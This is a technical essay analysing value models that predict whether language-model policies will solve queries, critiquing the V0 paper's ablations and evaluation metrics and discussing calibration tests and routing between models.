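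Across-policy accuracy measures how often a value model correctly predicts which of two checkpoints does better on the same query. On new queries, V0 was right 80% to 90% of the time, while the standard value model was right 30% to 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing and sometimes much worse.

None of these figures comes from a policy whose whole family was missing from V0's training. To examine that case, Zhang and colleagues trained V0 on one group of policies or tasks and tested it on another. They tested transfer from early checkpoints to late ones, from a weaker architecture to a stronger one, and from ordinary mathematics problems to competition problems and general science questions. They report that the AUC stayed high and stable across these tests.

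This is the most direct evidence that V0 can handle a policy it was not trained on, but it doesn't show that V0 uses what is distinctive in the new policy's record. The AUC compares different queries under one policy, and queries that are hard for one policy tend to be hard for others. A value model could therefore score well on a new policy using only what it had learned about query difficulty. Across-policy accuracy on unfamiliar architectures would be more informative, but the transfer comparison reports only AUC.

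Training on more policies can improve coverage. In *V0.5*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept V0's architecture and balance of losses but added the full Qwen3 series, from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, to the training policies. Training on about 424,000 examples took 128 GPUs roughly 40 hours. They still warn that V0 can give biased predictions on prompts unlike those in its training data, and their method checks its predictions against fresh attempts.

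### How long the record has to be

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of query-result pairs in the context:

| Pairs in context | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-policy AUC | 0.538 | 0.553 | 0.589 | 0.705 | 0.733 |
| Across-policy accuracy | 0.765 | 0.776 | 0.804 | 0.839 | 0.856 |

With 32 pairs, V0 already picks the better of two policies on a query about three times out of four, but it is little better than chance at predicting which queries a given policy will solve. A model that had learned only each policy's average performance would behave in roughly the same way.

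Here, though, the likely cause is too little evidence. Thirty-two results are enough to estimate an average to within about 0.09, which separates a weak checkpoint from a strong one, but far too few to show which of 1,008 feature columns matter for success. The ranking loss can't fix this because the table doesn't contain that information. Someone with 32 results from a newly released model could reasonably use V0 to judge whether the model is strong, but not what it is good at.

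AUC rises most between 128 and 256 context pairs. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the point where the context becomes dense enough to describe a policy. Their main experiments also use 256 pairs, so some of the increase may come from training V0 at that context size.

### Did the ranking loss prevent the shortcut?

If cross-entropy alone really drives a value model to the policy average, a V0 trained that way should have a within-policy AUC near 0.5, since a model that gives every query the same score can't rank them. It should still be good at comparing policies. Zhang and colleagues ran this experiment as part of an ablation study, in which researchers remove or replace one component at a time:

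| Version | Within-policy AUC | Across-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter and no training | 0.621 | 0.779 |
| Cross-entropy alone | 0.686 | 0.783 |
| Ranking loss alone | 0.578 | 0.611 |
| Both losses | 0.705 | 0.839 |

When trained with cross-entropy alone, V0 reached 0.686 and kept about nine tenths of the full version's margin over guessing, so it did not collapse to predicting the policy average.

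The top row is further evidence against the shortcut argument. In that version, frozen embeddings go straight into a frozen TabPFN, so V0 has learned nothing from any policy's results except those in the context. Adding an adapter and training it with cross-entropy raised within-policy AUC by 0.065 and left across-policy accuracy almost unchanged. If the shortcut had dominated training, it should have mainly improved comparisons between policies.

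The ranking loss was meant to improve the ranking of queries within a policy, but adding it to cross-entropy raised across-policy accuracy more (by 0.056) than within-policy AUC (by 0.019). Used alone, the ranking loss did worse than no training, even on within-policy AUC. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which V0 learned peculiarities of its training queries that don't carry over to others. The low across-policy accuracy of 0.611 is easier to explain, because the ranking loss doesn't put the scores of different policies on a common scale. Since the differences between the losses are small and the table has no error bars, the 0.019 gain is weak evidence that the ranking loss improves ranking within a policy.

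The design of the adapter made a bigger difference. A more conventional adapter, a small feed-forward network, had a within-policy AUC of 0.618 and an across-policy accuracy of 0.835. The most elaborate adapter scored 0.589 and 0.861, the best result for comparing policies and one of the worst for ranking queries. Training TabPFN along with the chosen adapter gave 0.594 and 0.822. These versions fit the shortcut argument much better than the one trained with cross-entropy alone. They apparently all used the ranking loss, so it didn't prevent this pattern. Overfitting is a simpler explanation. Validation performance peaked after 4 or 5 training steps for the feed-forward and most elaborate adapters, compared with 39 for the chosen adapter. An overfitted adapter gives TabPFN poor features for new queries but leaves the column of results intact, so V0 can still estimate how strong the policy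 is.

### Balanced labels may have removed the shortcut already

Another possible reason cross-entropy did so well is how Zhang and colleagues chose the training queries. The theorem requires policies to have different success rates in the training data. When they introduce it, they describe a "global" balance, in which half of all labels are positive, but the share is above half for strong policies and below half for weak ones. The theorem applies in that case.

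Their description of the experiments, however, suggests that they balanced each checkpoint separately. They balanced the training queries 1:1 between positive and negative, which yielded 200 to 800 "per step", depending on the policy's capability. Balancing each checkpoint separately would explain this variation, because the rarer label would limit how many queries they could use. But according to an appendix caption that covers both training and test queries, the ratio of positive to negative samples shifts as the policy improves, which suggests they didn't balance each checkpoint. The appendix's details on rollout sampling cover the number of answers and the randomness settings, and don't resolve the conflict.

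Which description is right matters because the theorem doesn't apply if every checkpoint has equal numbers of positive and negative training queries. Each policy's average label is then 0.5, so μ(C) is the same for all of them. Predicting a policy's real average would also increase the loss. If a policy succeeds on 20% of queries, always predicting 0.20 on a half-and-half sample gives an average loss of 1.32 bits, compared with 1 bit for always predicting 0.50.

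Balancing may not fully remove the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues use a "soft" cross-entropy, so the training targets are presumably success rates over ten attempts rather than labels. Suppose a strong policy's success rate averages 0.9 on its positive queries and 0.3 on its negative ones, while a weak policy's averages 0.7 and 0.1. With equal numbers of positives and negatives for each policy, their average targets are still 0.6 and 0.4. The value model could therefore still lower its loss by predicting the policy's strength, though by much less than in the original data.

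So the result for cross-entropy alone has two possible explanations. Training may not tend to get stuck on policy averages, or the choice of training queries may have removed most of the incentive to rely on them. Training with cross-entropy alone on naturally unbalanced labels would help distinguish between these explanations, but the loss comparison doesn't include such a run.

Balancing by checkpoint would also create a mismatch between a policy's record and its training queries. Zhang and colleagues left the contexts unbalanced, so the record of a policy that succeeds 20% of the time would contain about 51 successes in 256 results, while half of its training queries would be positive. Cross-entropy would then push V0 to predict more success than the record supports, or less for a policy that succeeds 80% of the time. The frozen TabPFN head probably reduces this bias, since it was built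 to predict from the record as given, but predictions for very weak and very strong policies could still be too close to 0.5.

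## Which tests reveal what a value model relies on?

Zhang and colleagues judge V0 mainly by within-policy AUC and across-policy accuracy. A model that knows only the policy prior gets exactly 0.5 on the first, but it can do well on the second if the stronger policy wins on most queries. A model that knows only query difficulty does the reverse. It can rank A's queries, but on any one query it gives A and B the same score, so it can't pick the better policy more often than chance. (Neither measure compares different attempts at the same query.)

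High across-policy accuracy is easiest to get when the policies are checkpoints of the same training run. Later checkpoints tend to be stronger, so a value model can often pick the better policy just by recognizing a strong record. But A and B win one query each, so the policy prior gets only half the choices right.

In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues attribute any within-policy AUC above 0.5 "exclusively" to I(Y; X | C), which they call causal reasoning. This attribution is correct only because I(Y; X | C) includes query difficulty.

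A within-policy AUC well above 0.5 doesn't prove that a value model uses any information about the particular policy. In the running example, a difficulty-only model always scores algebra above geometry. On single rollouts, its AUC is 0.865 for A, the same as with the exact success rates, and 0.448 for B, which is better at geometry. The average is about 0.66, compared with only 0.71 for a model with the exact success rates. These and later figures for A and B are calculated from their fictional success rates, not taken from the V0 paper.

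One of V0's baselines shows the same thing with real data. Zhang and colleagues had a reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, score the bare queries without any information about the policy. In the first epoch, its within-policy AUC was 0.540 for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, 0.613 for the 4-billion one and 0.659 for the 7-billion one. The last figure isn't far below the 0.693 that V0 reached for the same policy on new queries, although the test sets differ. The baseline may also understate how well difficulty alone predicts results, because reward models normally score answers. A fairer baseline would be a copy of V0 trained with records from randomly chosen policies, because it could learn difficulty but nothing about the policy in question.

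### Do the errors follow the averages?

The V0 appendix also contains two tests of a value model's errors, where an error is the prediction ŷ minus the true value y. The policy test correlates the errors with the policy prior μ(C), and the query test correlates them with query difficulty D:

$$\text{policy test} = \rho(\hat y - y,\ \mu(C)) \qquad \text{query test} = \rho(\hat y - y,\ D_x)$$

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings and runs from −1 to 1. If a value model's predictions are too high for strong policies and too low for weak ones, the policy test is positive. If its predictions are too high for hard queries, the query test is negative, because D is lower for harder queries.

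Zhang and colleagues report that both correlations moved toward zero as V0 trained, but not when they trained TabPFN along with the adapter. They conclude that V0's remaining errors are random noise and that V0 moved from relying on shortcuts to "robust causal reasoning".

Four simple predictors show why this doesn't follow. The table lists their errors on the running example, measured against the true success rates.

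| Prediction | A, algebra | A, geometry | B, algebra | B, geometry | Policy test | Query test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.50 | −0.45 | +0.25 | +0.15 | +0.05 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Policy's average | −0.35 | +0.35 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Query's average | −0.30 | +0.10 | +0.30 | −0.10 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Policy effect plus query effect | −0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |

A model that outputs only the policy's average passes the policy test, which is meant to detect dependence on the policy's record, and only the query test shows that the model ignores the query.

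The additive model in the bottom row passes both tests, although its predictions (0.75 and 0.45 for A, 0.55 and 0.25 for B) include no fit term and favor the wrong policy on geometry. Its errors are the fit terms with their signs reversed, so collecting more rollouts wouldn't change them. Two correlations of zero are evidence that a value model has no leftover bias tied to the averages, but they aren't evidence of reasoning.

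The top row shows a smaller flaw. Always predicting 0.50 underrates A by 0.10 on average and overrates B by the same amount. The policy test doesn't detect this because it uses a rank correlation, which ignores the size of the errors. An ordinary correlation would be negative here.

A perfect model can also fail these tests. If the true values are single results, 1 or 0, instead of success rates, a model that predicts every success rate exactly gets −0.24 on the policy test and −0.09 on the query test. When a policy nearly always succeeds, most of the errors are slightly negative and a few are large and positive. Although these errors average out to zero, their ranks don't. Averages over ten attempts, like those used for V0, reduce this problem but don't remove it for success rates near 0 or 1.

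### Calibration within groups

Another way to look for hidden errors is to check calibration separately in many groups of cases, which may overlap. Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated in each group. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) explains why calibration on average is too weak for language models. A predictor could be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about US state capitals, and still look calibrated over both.

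Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, measure the error of a predictor f in a group g as

$$K(f, g) = \sum_v \Pr[f = v \mid g]\,\big(v - \mathbb{E}[y \mid f = v,\ g]\big)^2$$

A group's calibration error, K, is the sum of a weighted squared gap for each predicted value v. The gap is the difference between v and the actual success rate among the group's cases that receive that prediction, and the weight is the fraction of the group's cases that receive it. The predictor is approximately multicalibrated if K is small in every group, though K may be larger in rarer groups.

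This can detect what the residual tests miss. Suppose A and B each have a counterpart with the same average but the opposite fit. A's counterpart solves 55% of algebra queries and 65% of geometry queries, and B's solves 75% and 5%. The additive model's predictions don't change, and they are now perfectly calibrated overall. For example, attempts with a prediction of 0.75 succeed 95% of the time under A and 55% under A's counterpart, which averages to 75%. The model still passes both residual tests, but within A's results alone every prediction is off by 0.20, so K is 0.04.

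The choice of groups determines what the test can detect. If each policy is a group, a model that always outputs the policy's average passes, and catching it requires groups of queries. If each combination of policy and topic is a group, a model passes only if it predicts how well each policy does on each topic. But these groups quickly become small. With 256 results spread evenly over ten topics, the standard error for one topic is about 0.10.

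Canceling errors of this kind occur in practice. Fedorova and colleagues predicted whether answers by one language model, Qwen3-8B, were correct, and calibrated the predictions by topic. Among computer-security answers with predictions between 70% and 80%, the average prediction was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model had considered several plausible answers in its trace, and 90.6% otherwise, though the average prediction was almost the same in both groups. This example is small, with 53 answers in the more accurate group, but adding groups based on features of the trace also lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four question sets, compared with topic groups alone. The study included only one language model, so it could not group by policy, but the same method would work for that.

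### Comparing with a model that has no fit

A more direct test is to build an additive model from policy strength and query difficulty, and check whether the value model predicts better. If the additive model is well built, any improvement over it has to come from the fit between particular policies and particular queries. For new queries, the additive model needs to estimate difficulty from the text, using a predictor that could be trained on results pooled across policies.

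Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, made a comparison of this kind to find out whether language models specialize. They started with a Rasch model, which adds strength and difficulty in log-odds, and then included up to eight fit terms per language model:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta_i - d_j + p_i \cdot f_j$$

In the last term, the vector p describes what language model i is good at, and f describes what query j requires. For each query, the result of one of 26 language models was hidden, the query's difficulty and features were estimated from the other models' results, and the hidden result was predicted. Adding the fit terms lowered the log loss from 0.27 to 0.24, with an uncertainty of 0.02 on each figure.

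That gain is small, even though the setup uses the results of 25 other models, which a value model can't look up because it has to work from the query's text. The two-dimensional map of 1,348 language models gave a similarly modest improvement. Fit may matter more elsewhere, because these 26 models range from cheap to expensive, which makes differences in overall strength dominate. Wang and colleagues note that specialization can still matter when choosing among the strongest models. They also recorded only one attempt per model and query, which makes fit harder to estimate.

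The result means that overall scores are a poor test of whether a value model captures fit, because on a collection like this one, a model that doesn't account for fit at all could still come close to the best achievable loss.

### Scoring only the reversals

Scoring only the queries on which the usually weaker policy wins gives fit more weight. For A and B, these are the geometry queries. A value model that relies on overall strength gets every one of these choices wrong, whether or not it also accounts for difficulty, while a model that predicts the exact success rates gets them all right. A model that always picks the weaker policy would also get a perfect score, so the score on the remaining queries must be reported as well.

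Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used a closely related test to check whether a language model's internal activity contains information about its own success that other models' activity lacks. They trained simple predictors on the activity of three language models while the models read each question. Some predicted whether the same model would answer correctly, and others whether a different model would. On the full test sets, a model's own activity predicted its success little or no better than another model's activity did. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a predictor could do well on one model by detecting which questions were hard for another.

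Ashuach and colleagues then scored the same predictors only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Now a model's own activity gave better forecasts on factual questions, but still not on mathematics. The advantage was small. In a version of the experiment with a fourth, larger model, it was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUC on two of the three factual datasets.

In this subset, the target model is wrong whenever the other model is right, so a predictor that picks up signs of the other model's success will do badly. This could create an apparent advantage for a model's own activity. But the same handicap applies to mathematics, where no advantage appeared, so it probably isn't the whole explanation.

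*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test of systems that choose a language model for each query. On queries that only a few of the available models solve, the systems missed a correct model 5.3 to 12.1 times as often as on other queries. They kept choosing the models that are strongest overall, although the correct models were spread more evenly. Over all queries, the same kinds of systems ranked 64% to 89% of pairs of a correct and an incorrect model in the right order. A value model can therefore compare policies decently overall and still fail on the queries where the match between policy and query matters most.

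Luck can produce false reversals. If two policies solve a query 60% and 50% of the time and each tries once, they disagree half the time, and the weaker policy succeeds in 40% of those disagreements. The test would mark a perfect value model wrong every time the weaker policy succeeds alone. Picking the reversals with one set of rollouts and scoring the predictions on another fixes this.

### Swapping the record

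The tests so far compare predictions with results. One can also change the value model's input and watch the output. Keep the query fixed, replace A's capability context with B's, and the prediction should change as follows:

| Value model | Change on algebra | Change on geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Exact success rates | −0.60 | +0.20 |
| Policy's average | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Query's average | 0 | 0 |
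| Policy effect plus query effect | −0.20 | −0.20 |

Across-policy accuracy already involves such a swap, but it measures only the direction of the change in prediction. The size of the change and how it varies across queries are more informative. A model that has not learned fit shifts every prediction by the same amount, at least on the scale where its effects add up, while a model that has learned fit should move some predictions up and others down.

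A sharper version keeps the policy's average constant by shuffling the results among the 256 queries in A's record. The record then no longer shows that A fails at geometry, so V0's prediction for the geometry query should rise from about 0.25 toward 0.60. If it barely moves, V0 wasn't using the information about which queries A had solved. A shuffled record doesn't resemble any real policy's, so an odd response would be hard to interpret. Swapping in the record of a real policy with the same average and opposite strengths avoids this problem, if one can find such a policy.

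The nearest published experiment removes the policy's identity instead of swapping it. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict whether answers from eight models, including itself, were correct. The prompt named the model that had answered. For a version that was given a multiple-choice question and the chosen option, leaving the name out of training lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3% and AUC from 0.852 to 0.847. The name therefore helped only a little, but this predictor could also judge the answer itself, which V0 can't do. Putting the wrong name in the original predictor's prompt would show how it used the name, which retraining without the name doesn't.

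### New queries and new policies

These tests mean little if the value model has memorized the cases. Familiarity with the queries probably inflated V0's own first-epoch scores, so the tests need, at a minimum, to hold out whole queries. Holding out single results isn't enough, because the same query remains in the training data with results from other policies.

Holding out whole policies is also necessary, but a value model can do well on an unfamiliar policy either by using the policy's record correctly or by hardly needing it. Xiao and colleagues tested their general predictor on Phi-3-mini, which was not in its training data. Its predictions were correct for 80.0% of Phi-3-mini's answers, compared with 78.7% for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own results. The general predictor had only the policy's name and no record of its results, so it must have worked mostly from the questions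 and answers.

New kinds of queries can affect ranking and calibration differently. When Xiao and colleagues tested a predictor trained on MMLU questions on TriviaQA, its AUC was 0.896, as good as that of a predictor trained on TriviaQA. But its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the predictor trained on TriviaQA. Recalibrating on 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031.

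Even with new queries, a value model can score well by recognizing the type of query. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend scoring difficulty predictions separately within each data source. If the mathematics problems in the training data are mostly hard, a predictor may rate even trivial ones as hard. Computing within-policy AUC over geometry queries alone likewise removes any advantage from predicting that geometry is harder than algebra. To test fit as well, the “value model” would have to pick the right policy on reversals among those queries, with both the queries and the policies new to it.

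## What must a value model know to choose between policies?

That depends on the choice, because a comparison cancels whatever the options share. If A and B face the same geometry query, its difficulty can't favor either of them. In the additive split, four common decisions work out like this:

| Decision | What drops out | What still matters |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a policy for one query | Query difficulty | Policy prior and fit |
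| Choose queries for one policy | Policy prior | Query difficulty and fit |
| Choose among one policy's attempts at one query | Policy prior, query difficulty and fit | Trace contribution |
| Rank policies over a fixed set of queries | Query difficulty and fit | Policy prior |

Fit does not affect the overall ranking because a policy's fit terms sum to zero over the queries that define its average. Choosing queries comes up mainly in training, and choosing among attempts comes up when a policy has written several answers but can submit only one. The rest of this section is about choosing and ranking policies.

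Suppose half the queries are algebra and half are geometry. Always using A succeeds 60% of the time. Using A for algebra and B for geometry raises this to 70%, the average of A's 95% on algebra and B's 45% on geometry. The ten-point gain comes entirely from fit, so a value model given only the policy priors misses it and picks A every time, even if it is also given query difficulty.

Researchers often compare such systems with an oracle, which picks a policy that succeeded after seeing every policy's result. At least one of A and B solves the algebra query 97% of the time and the geometry query 59% of the time, so the oracle scores 78% on average. A perfect value model scores 70%. The eight-point difference comes from luck in individual attempts, which no model can predict beforehand.

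Difficulty matters again when the policies have different prices. In the earlier log-odds example, the stronger policy led by 0.22 on the easy query and by 0.46 on the hard one. If its extra cost is worth 0.30 of a success, the weaker policy is the better choice for the easy query and the stronger policy is the better choice for the hard one.

### Can the text stand in for the policy?

A value model with no information about the policy gives two policies the same score on a bare query, so it can't choose between them. Once a policy has written some text, that text might show how capable the policy is. Some researchers have hoped that this makes a separate description of the policy unnecessary.

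*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this view. It concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward is a learned estimate of what people prefer. The usual method first trains a reward model on preference data, then a critic that keeps learning alongside the policy. Huang and colleagues instead train a single "global value model" on the same data, freeze it, and use it to guide the policy's training.

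The paper gives two reasons why this should work. It argues that a critic that learns from the reward model adds no new information, because the reward model doesn't change during training. It also argues that rewards are "largely policy-invariant", since what matters is whether the solution is correct or preferred, whoever wrote it.

The argument about rewards holds for finished answers but not for values. A correct solution to the geometry query earns 1 under either policy, but B finds one nearly twice as often as A. The argument about information is also incomplete, because a critic can learn from new rollouts how the policy is changing, even if the reward model is frozen. Huang and colleagues prove an equivalence, but they assume the frozen model is already close to the current policy's true values. If A's success rate on geometry rises from 0.25 to 0.70, no fixed prediction is within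 0.2 of both rates.

A frozen model could still work if its input described the policy, but Huang and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about whether it does. In the method section, the value model also receives question-answer pairs that the policy produced in unrelated contexts. This is much like V0's capability context, except that it has text where V0 has a column of results. But they later call the model "policy-agnostic", and the training examples they describe contain only a prompt, a response and a reward.

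Training with the frozen model raised Llama3-8B-Instruct's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 20.6 to 39.2, while PPO raised it to 36.3. The method also cut training time by 30–45%. The frozen model scored higher than PPO's critic both on held-out preference data (68.1 to 60.6) and on prompts from a different dataset (63.3 to 57.5).

None of this shows that a value model can choose between policies without knowing them. The preference data consist of finished responses, many written by other models, so a high score requires recognizing good text, not forecasting what the current policy will write. Training a single policy mostly requires telling its better continuations from its worse ones, which a model could do well while giving every policy the same value. Huang and colleagues themselves warn that frozen guidance may fail when conditions change a lot.

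Zhang and colleagues use the complex-number problem described earlier to argue that the text isn't enough. The problem is to find the minimum of |z − 1 − i|, rounded to an integer, when z − 4/z is purely imaginary. A model with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 4 billion both find that z lies on the imaginary axis or on the circle x² + y² = 4. Only the larger model then finds that the point (1, 1) is inside the circle, which makes the shortest distance 2 − √2, or about 0.59.

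A single case doesn't show how often two policies write the same opening. This one is an odd choice for showing that the small model's value is near 0, because a solver that ignored the circle would still be marked correct. The correct answer rounds to 1, which is also the exact distance from (1, 1) to the imaginary axis.

The example doesn't count against a value model that also takes samples of the policy's other work as input, as in Huang and colleagues' method section. Two policies can produce the same opening on one query and still differ clearly over a few hundred others.

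### How wrong is a score that ignores the policy?

Park and colleagues tested a process reward model that receives no information about which language model wrote the text. They used it to score partial solutions by six language models, then compared the scores with how often each model's continuations succeeded. On MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, the calibration error was 0.28 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.10 for the much stronger Qwen-2.5-7B. Most of the error was overestimation. Comparing the two models' raw scores would therefore give the weaker one an undeserved advantage of roughly 0.18.

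On the harder problems Park and colleagues tested, from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the strongest of the six models was overestimated more than a much weaker one, although they describe the overestimation as worse for weaker models. The calibration error was 0.51 for R1-Qwen-7B, the strongest, which solves 14% of these problems on the first try, and 0.24 for Llama-3.2-1B, which solves 0.4%. Nearly all of this error was overestimation, so the average scores must have been near 0.65 and 0.24.

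The process reward model gave much higher scores to the stronger model's text, which somewhat supports the idea that the policy can be identified from its text. But the gap between the scores was about three times the gap between the success rates.

Before the policy has written anything, there is no text to evaluate, so the uncalibrated scores gave all six models the same number of attempts per problem. After recalibration, Qwen-2.5-7B got about 15 attempts per problem on MATH500, while Llama-3.2-1B got 41. On AIME, every model got between 58 and the maximum of 64.

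They recalibrated the process reward model by sampling continuations of partial solutions to 500 training problems, then replacing the model's final layer with one that predicts the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the success rate. They set the number of attempts using the 10th percentile, because an estimate that is right on average leads to too few attempts whenever the true rate is lower than the estimate. On AIME, recalibration reduced the Brier score for R1-Qwen-7B from 0.41 to 0.07. Simpler corrections, which apply the same rule to every score, worked for some weak models on MATH500 but generally failed on AIME.

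Recalibration matters for comparing policies, and it needs fresh rollouts from each policy because the calibration data supplies the information about that policy.

### Does a policy know its own chances best?

If each policy could predict its own success better than any other model could, one could choose the policy that predicted the highest chance of success for itself. Xiao and colleagues tested whether language models have this advantage. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer it correctly on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Llama3-70B predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, no better than Qwen2.5-72B, which predicted Llama3-70B's results with 78.2% accuracy.

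Accuracy is a weak measure here. Llama3-70B answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted success would do about as well as either model. Self-knowledge could therefore exist but barely affect these figures. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions on which two models differed, they did find a small advantage for a model's own internal activity on factual questions.

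When the predictors could also see the answer, Qwen2.5-72B judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama3-70B did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to its knowledge, since it scores 83.5% on MMLU. A knowledgeable judge can often recognize a wrong answer by reading it.

Xiao and colleagues trained a general predictor on the results of eight language models. It was on average 2.2 percentage points more accurate than eight separate predictors, each trained on one model, and its AUC was 0.041 higher. When the predictors were given only the question, the general predictor's advantage was about 2 points, which Xiao and colleagues link to questions that are easy for most models. Pooling results across policies therefore helps a value model learn how difficult a query is. Difficulty is useful for forecasting, but it cancels when choosing a policy for a given query because every policy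 faces the same query.

Past results can also help a predictor without training it. Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the five most similar past cases, a small capability context, before each prediction about Gemma3-27B. This raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 80.7% to 83.3%. The smaller Qwen3-8B barely improved, so a predictor must be able to interpret a record to benefit from it.

### Routing between language models

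A router chooses a language model for each query. Zhang and colleagues used V0 as a router for 11 open models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks. V0 made a prediction for each model from that model's capability context, and the router chose the model with the highest prediction.

To include cost, they changed the results in the context. Each past result r, which is 1 or 0, becomes

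$$r^{\beta} = \beta r + (1-\beta)(1-\tilde{c})$$

where c̃ is the cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how much success counts relative to cost. At β = 0.5, an expensive success with a cost of 0.8 becomes 0.60, and a cheap failure with a cost of 0.1 becomes 0.45. If prices change or a new model becomes available, the router needs only new contexts and no retraining.

Zhang and colleagues report that V0 offered better combinations of accuracy and cost than two earlier routers, EmbedLLM and Model-SAT. They show this as a curve without listing V0's scores. Their figures for the individual models do show what a router has to beat:

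| Choice | Average success rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.675 | 27,428 |
| Always Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.651 | 13,577 |
| Coin flip between the two | 0.663 | 20,503 |

The 4B model gets 96% of the best model's success rate at half the cost. The coin flip, calculated here from the other two rows, doesn't use the query, so reaching 0.663 at the same cost is not evidence that a router can predict fit or difficulty.

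Choosing a model by topic would also improve results very little. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct has the highest score on 11 of the 12 benchmarks. The exception is AMC 2023, a mathematics competition, where the 4B model leads 0.740 to 0.710. Using the best model for each benchmark would raise the average only from 0.675 to about 0.678. A larger gain would require knowing which model suits which query within a benchmark.

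The possible savings depend on the cost formula. Zhang and colleagues multiply the average number of tokens by a factor based on model size, which is 4 for the 4B model and 15 for the 30B-A3B models. But the 30B-A3B models use only about 3 billion parameters per token. If their factor were 3, the best model's cost would drop to about 5,500. It would then perform better than the 4B model at a lower cost, so there would be little reason to route between them.

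### Why simple routers do as well as complex ones

Other routers have also had little success matching models to queries. Lu and colleagues compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best averaged 77.01% accuracy, while a nearest-neighbor router, which picks the model that did best on similar past queries, averaged 76.95%. Even the best routers were 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below the oracle, depending on the benchmark. Lu and colleagues then trained eight routers on about 302,000 queries instead of 23,000, with larger encoders and more thorough fine-tuning. Accuracy rose by only 1.24 points on average.

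*LLMRouterBench* (2026) likewise found that the leading methods performed similarly and often failed to choose the only model that could solve a query. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) reported that nearest-neighbor routers matched or beat complex ones. The nearest-neighbor routers also lost fewer points on unfamiliar kinds of queries, 2.63 compared with 6.67 for the complex routers.

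In extreme cases, a router sends almost every query to the same model. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) credits Lai and Ye with documenting this "routing collapse". They found that as the budget grows, routers that predict a score for each model increasingly choose the most expensive model, even when a cheaper one would do.

A router can collapse even if its value model has learned something about fit. Suppose the model has learned the policy priors and query difficulties for A and B, but only 40% of each fit term. For geometry, it predicts 0.37 for A and 0.33 for B, so the router still picks A. As the model learns more of the fit, its predictions improve, but no choice changes until it has learned more than half.

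A router can favor a model that isn't the strongest. In one test in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the smallest model was the correct choice for 79.3% of queries, and all three versions of the router chose it almost every time. Changing the input features made almost no difference. The router solved 78.7% of these queries, compared with 86.6% for the oracle. On medical exam questions, where the small model was much weaker, the router solved 39.2%, compared with about 83% for the oracle.

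*Breaking the Tie* (2026) attributes collapse to noisy training labels. In the running example, if A and B each try the geometry query once and only one succeeds, 29% of the time it is A, the worse policy for that query, so single results are often misleading. The paper proposes grouping similar queries and training on each group's success rates. This worked better than the competing routers in the paper's tests, but averaging over a group also hides differences in how well a policy suits the individual queries in it.

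Noise probably isn't the main reason routers fall short of the oracle. When Lu and colleagues replaced single results on one benchmark with the majority result of ten attempts, the oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, leaving about 93% of its gap to the best router. The 81.7% isn't quite what a perfect value model would score, because a majority vote treats a policy that succeeds 60% of the time as if it always succeeded. But training on far more data, which should also have averaged out much of the noise, helped only a little.

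Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, found that most of the benefit of matching models to questions came from matching them to types of task. Lee ran 14 models on 294 questions twice, with identical settings, and 5.37% of the individual results changed. To limit the effect of luck, Lee counted a model as correct only if it was right both times. By that standard, the best single model got 29 questions wrong that at least one other model got right. Assigning one model to each type of task in advance fixed 21 of them, which left 8 for a router that reads each query.

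Routing questions with the fixed table that Lee adopted produced 262 correct answers for $3.33, while the best single model produced 245 for $7.69. A table that sends algebra to A and geometry to B is of the same kind, and a value model needs only each policy's record by topic to produce it.

Wang and colleagues are more pessimistic. They built a router that avoids several failings of commercial routers, including what they call "difficulty blindness". On a well-chosen pair of models, its results were within noise of random routing. They also found that adding more models to the pair would gain at most 1 percentage point, even if the router knew each query's difficulty perfectly. They conclude that when a commercial router does worse than random, the more likely cause is a poor selection of models. Selecting models requires mostly policy priors and prices.

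If the query alone contains too little information to tell which model suits it, a router could also look at the beginning of each model's answer, as Lu and colleagues suggest. Several models would then have to start answering every query. If their answers began similarly, as on the complex-number problem, the router would still have to guess.

### Choosing an agent set-up for each query

Fit can be much larger when the options differ in more than the underlying model. In *Dynamic Harness Search*, Sagar, Li and colleagues (2026) choose among harnesses. A harness specifies which AI agents work on a task, what instructions and tools they have, and how they pass results to one another, so the same language model in two harnesses is in effect two policies.

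On questions about financial documents, harnesses with at least four agents were about 50 percentage points more accurate than those with one. On arithmetic word problems, the larger harnesses used about 19 times as many tokens as the single-agent ones with little difference in accuracy, so no single harness is a good choice for both kinds of question.

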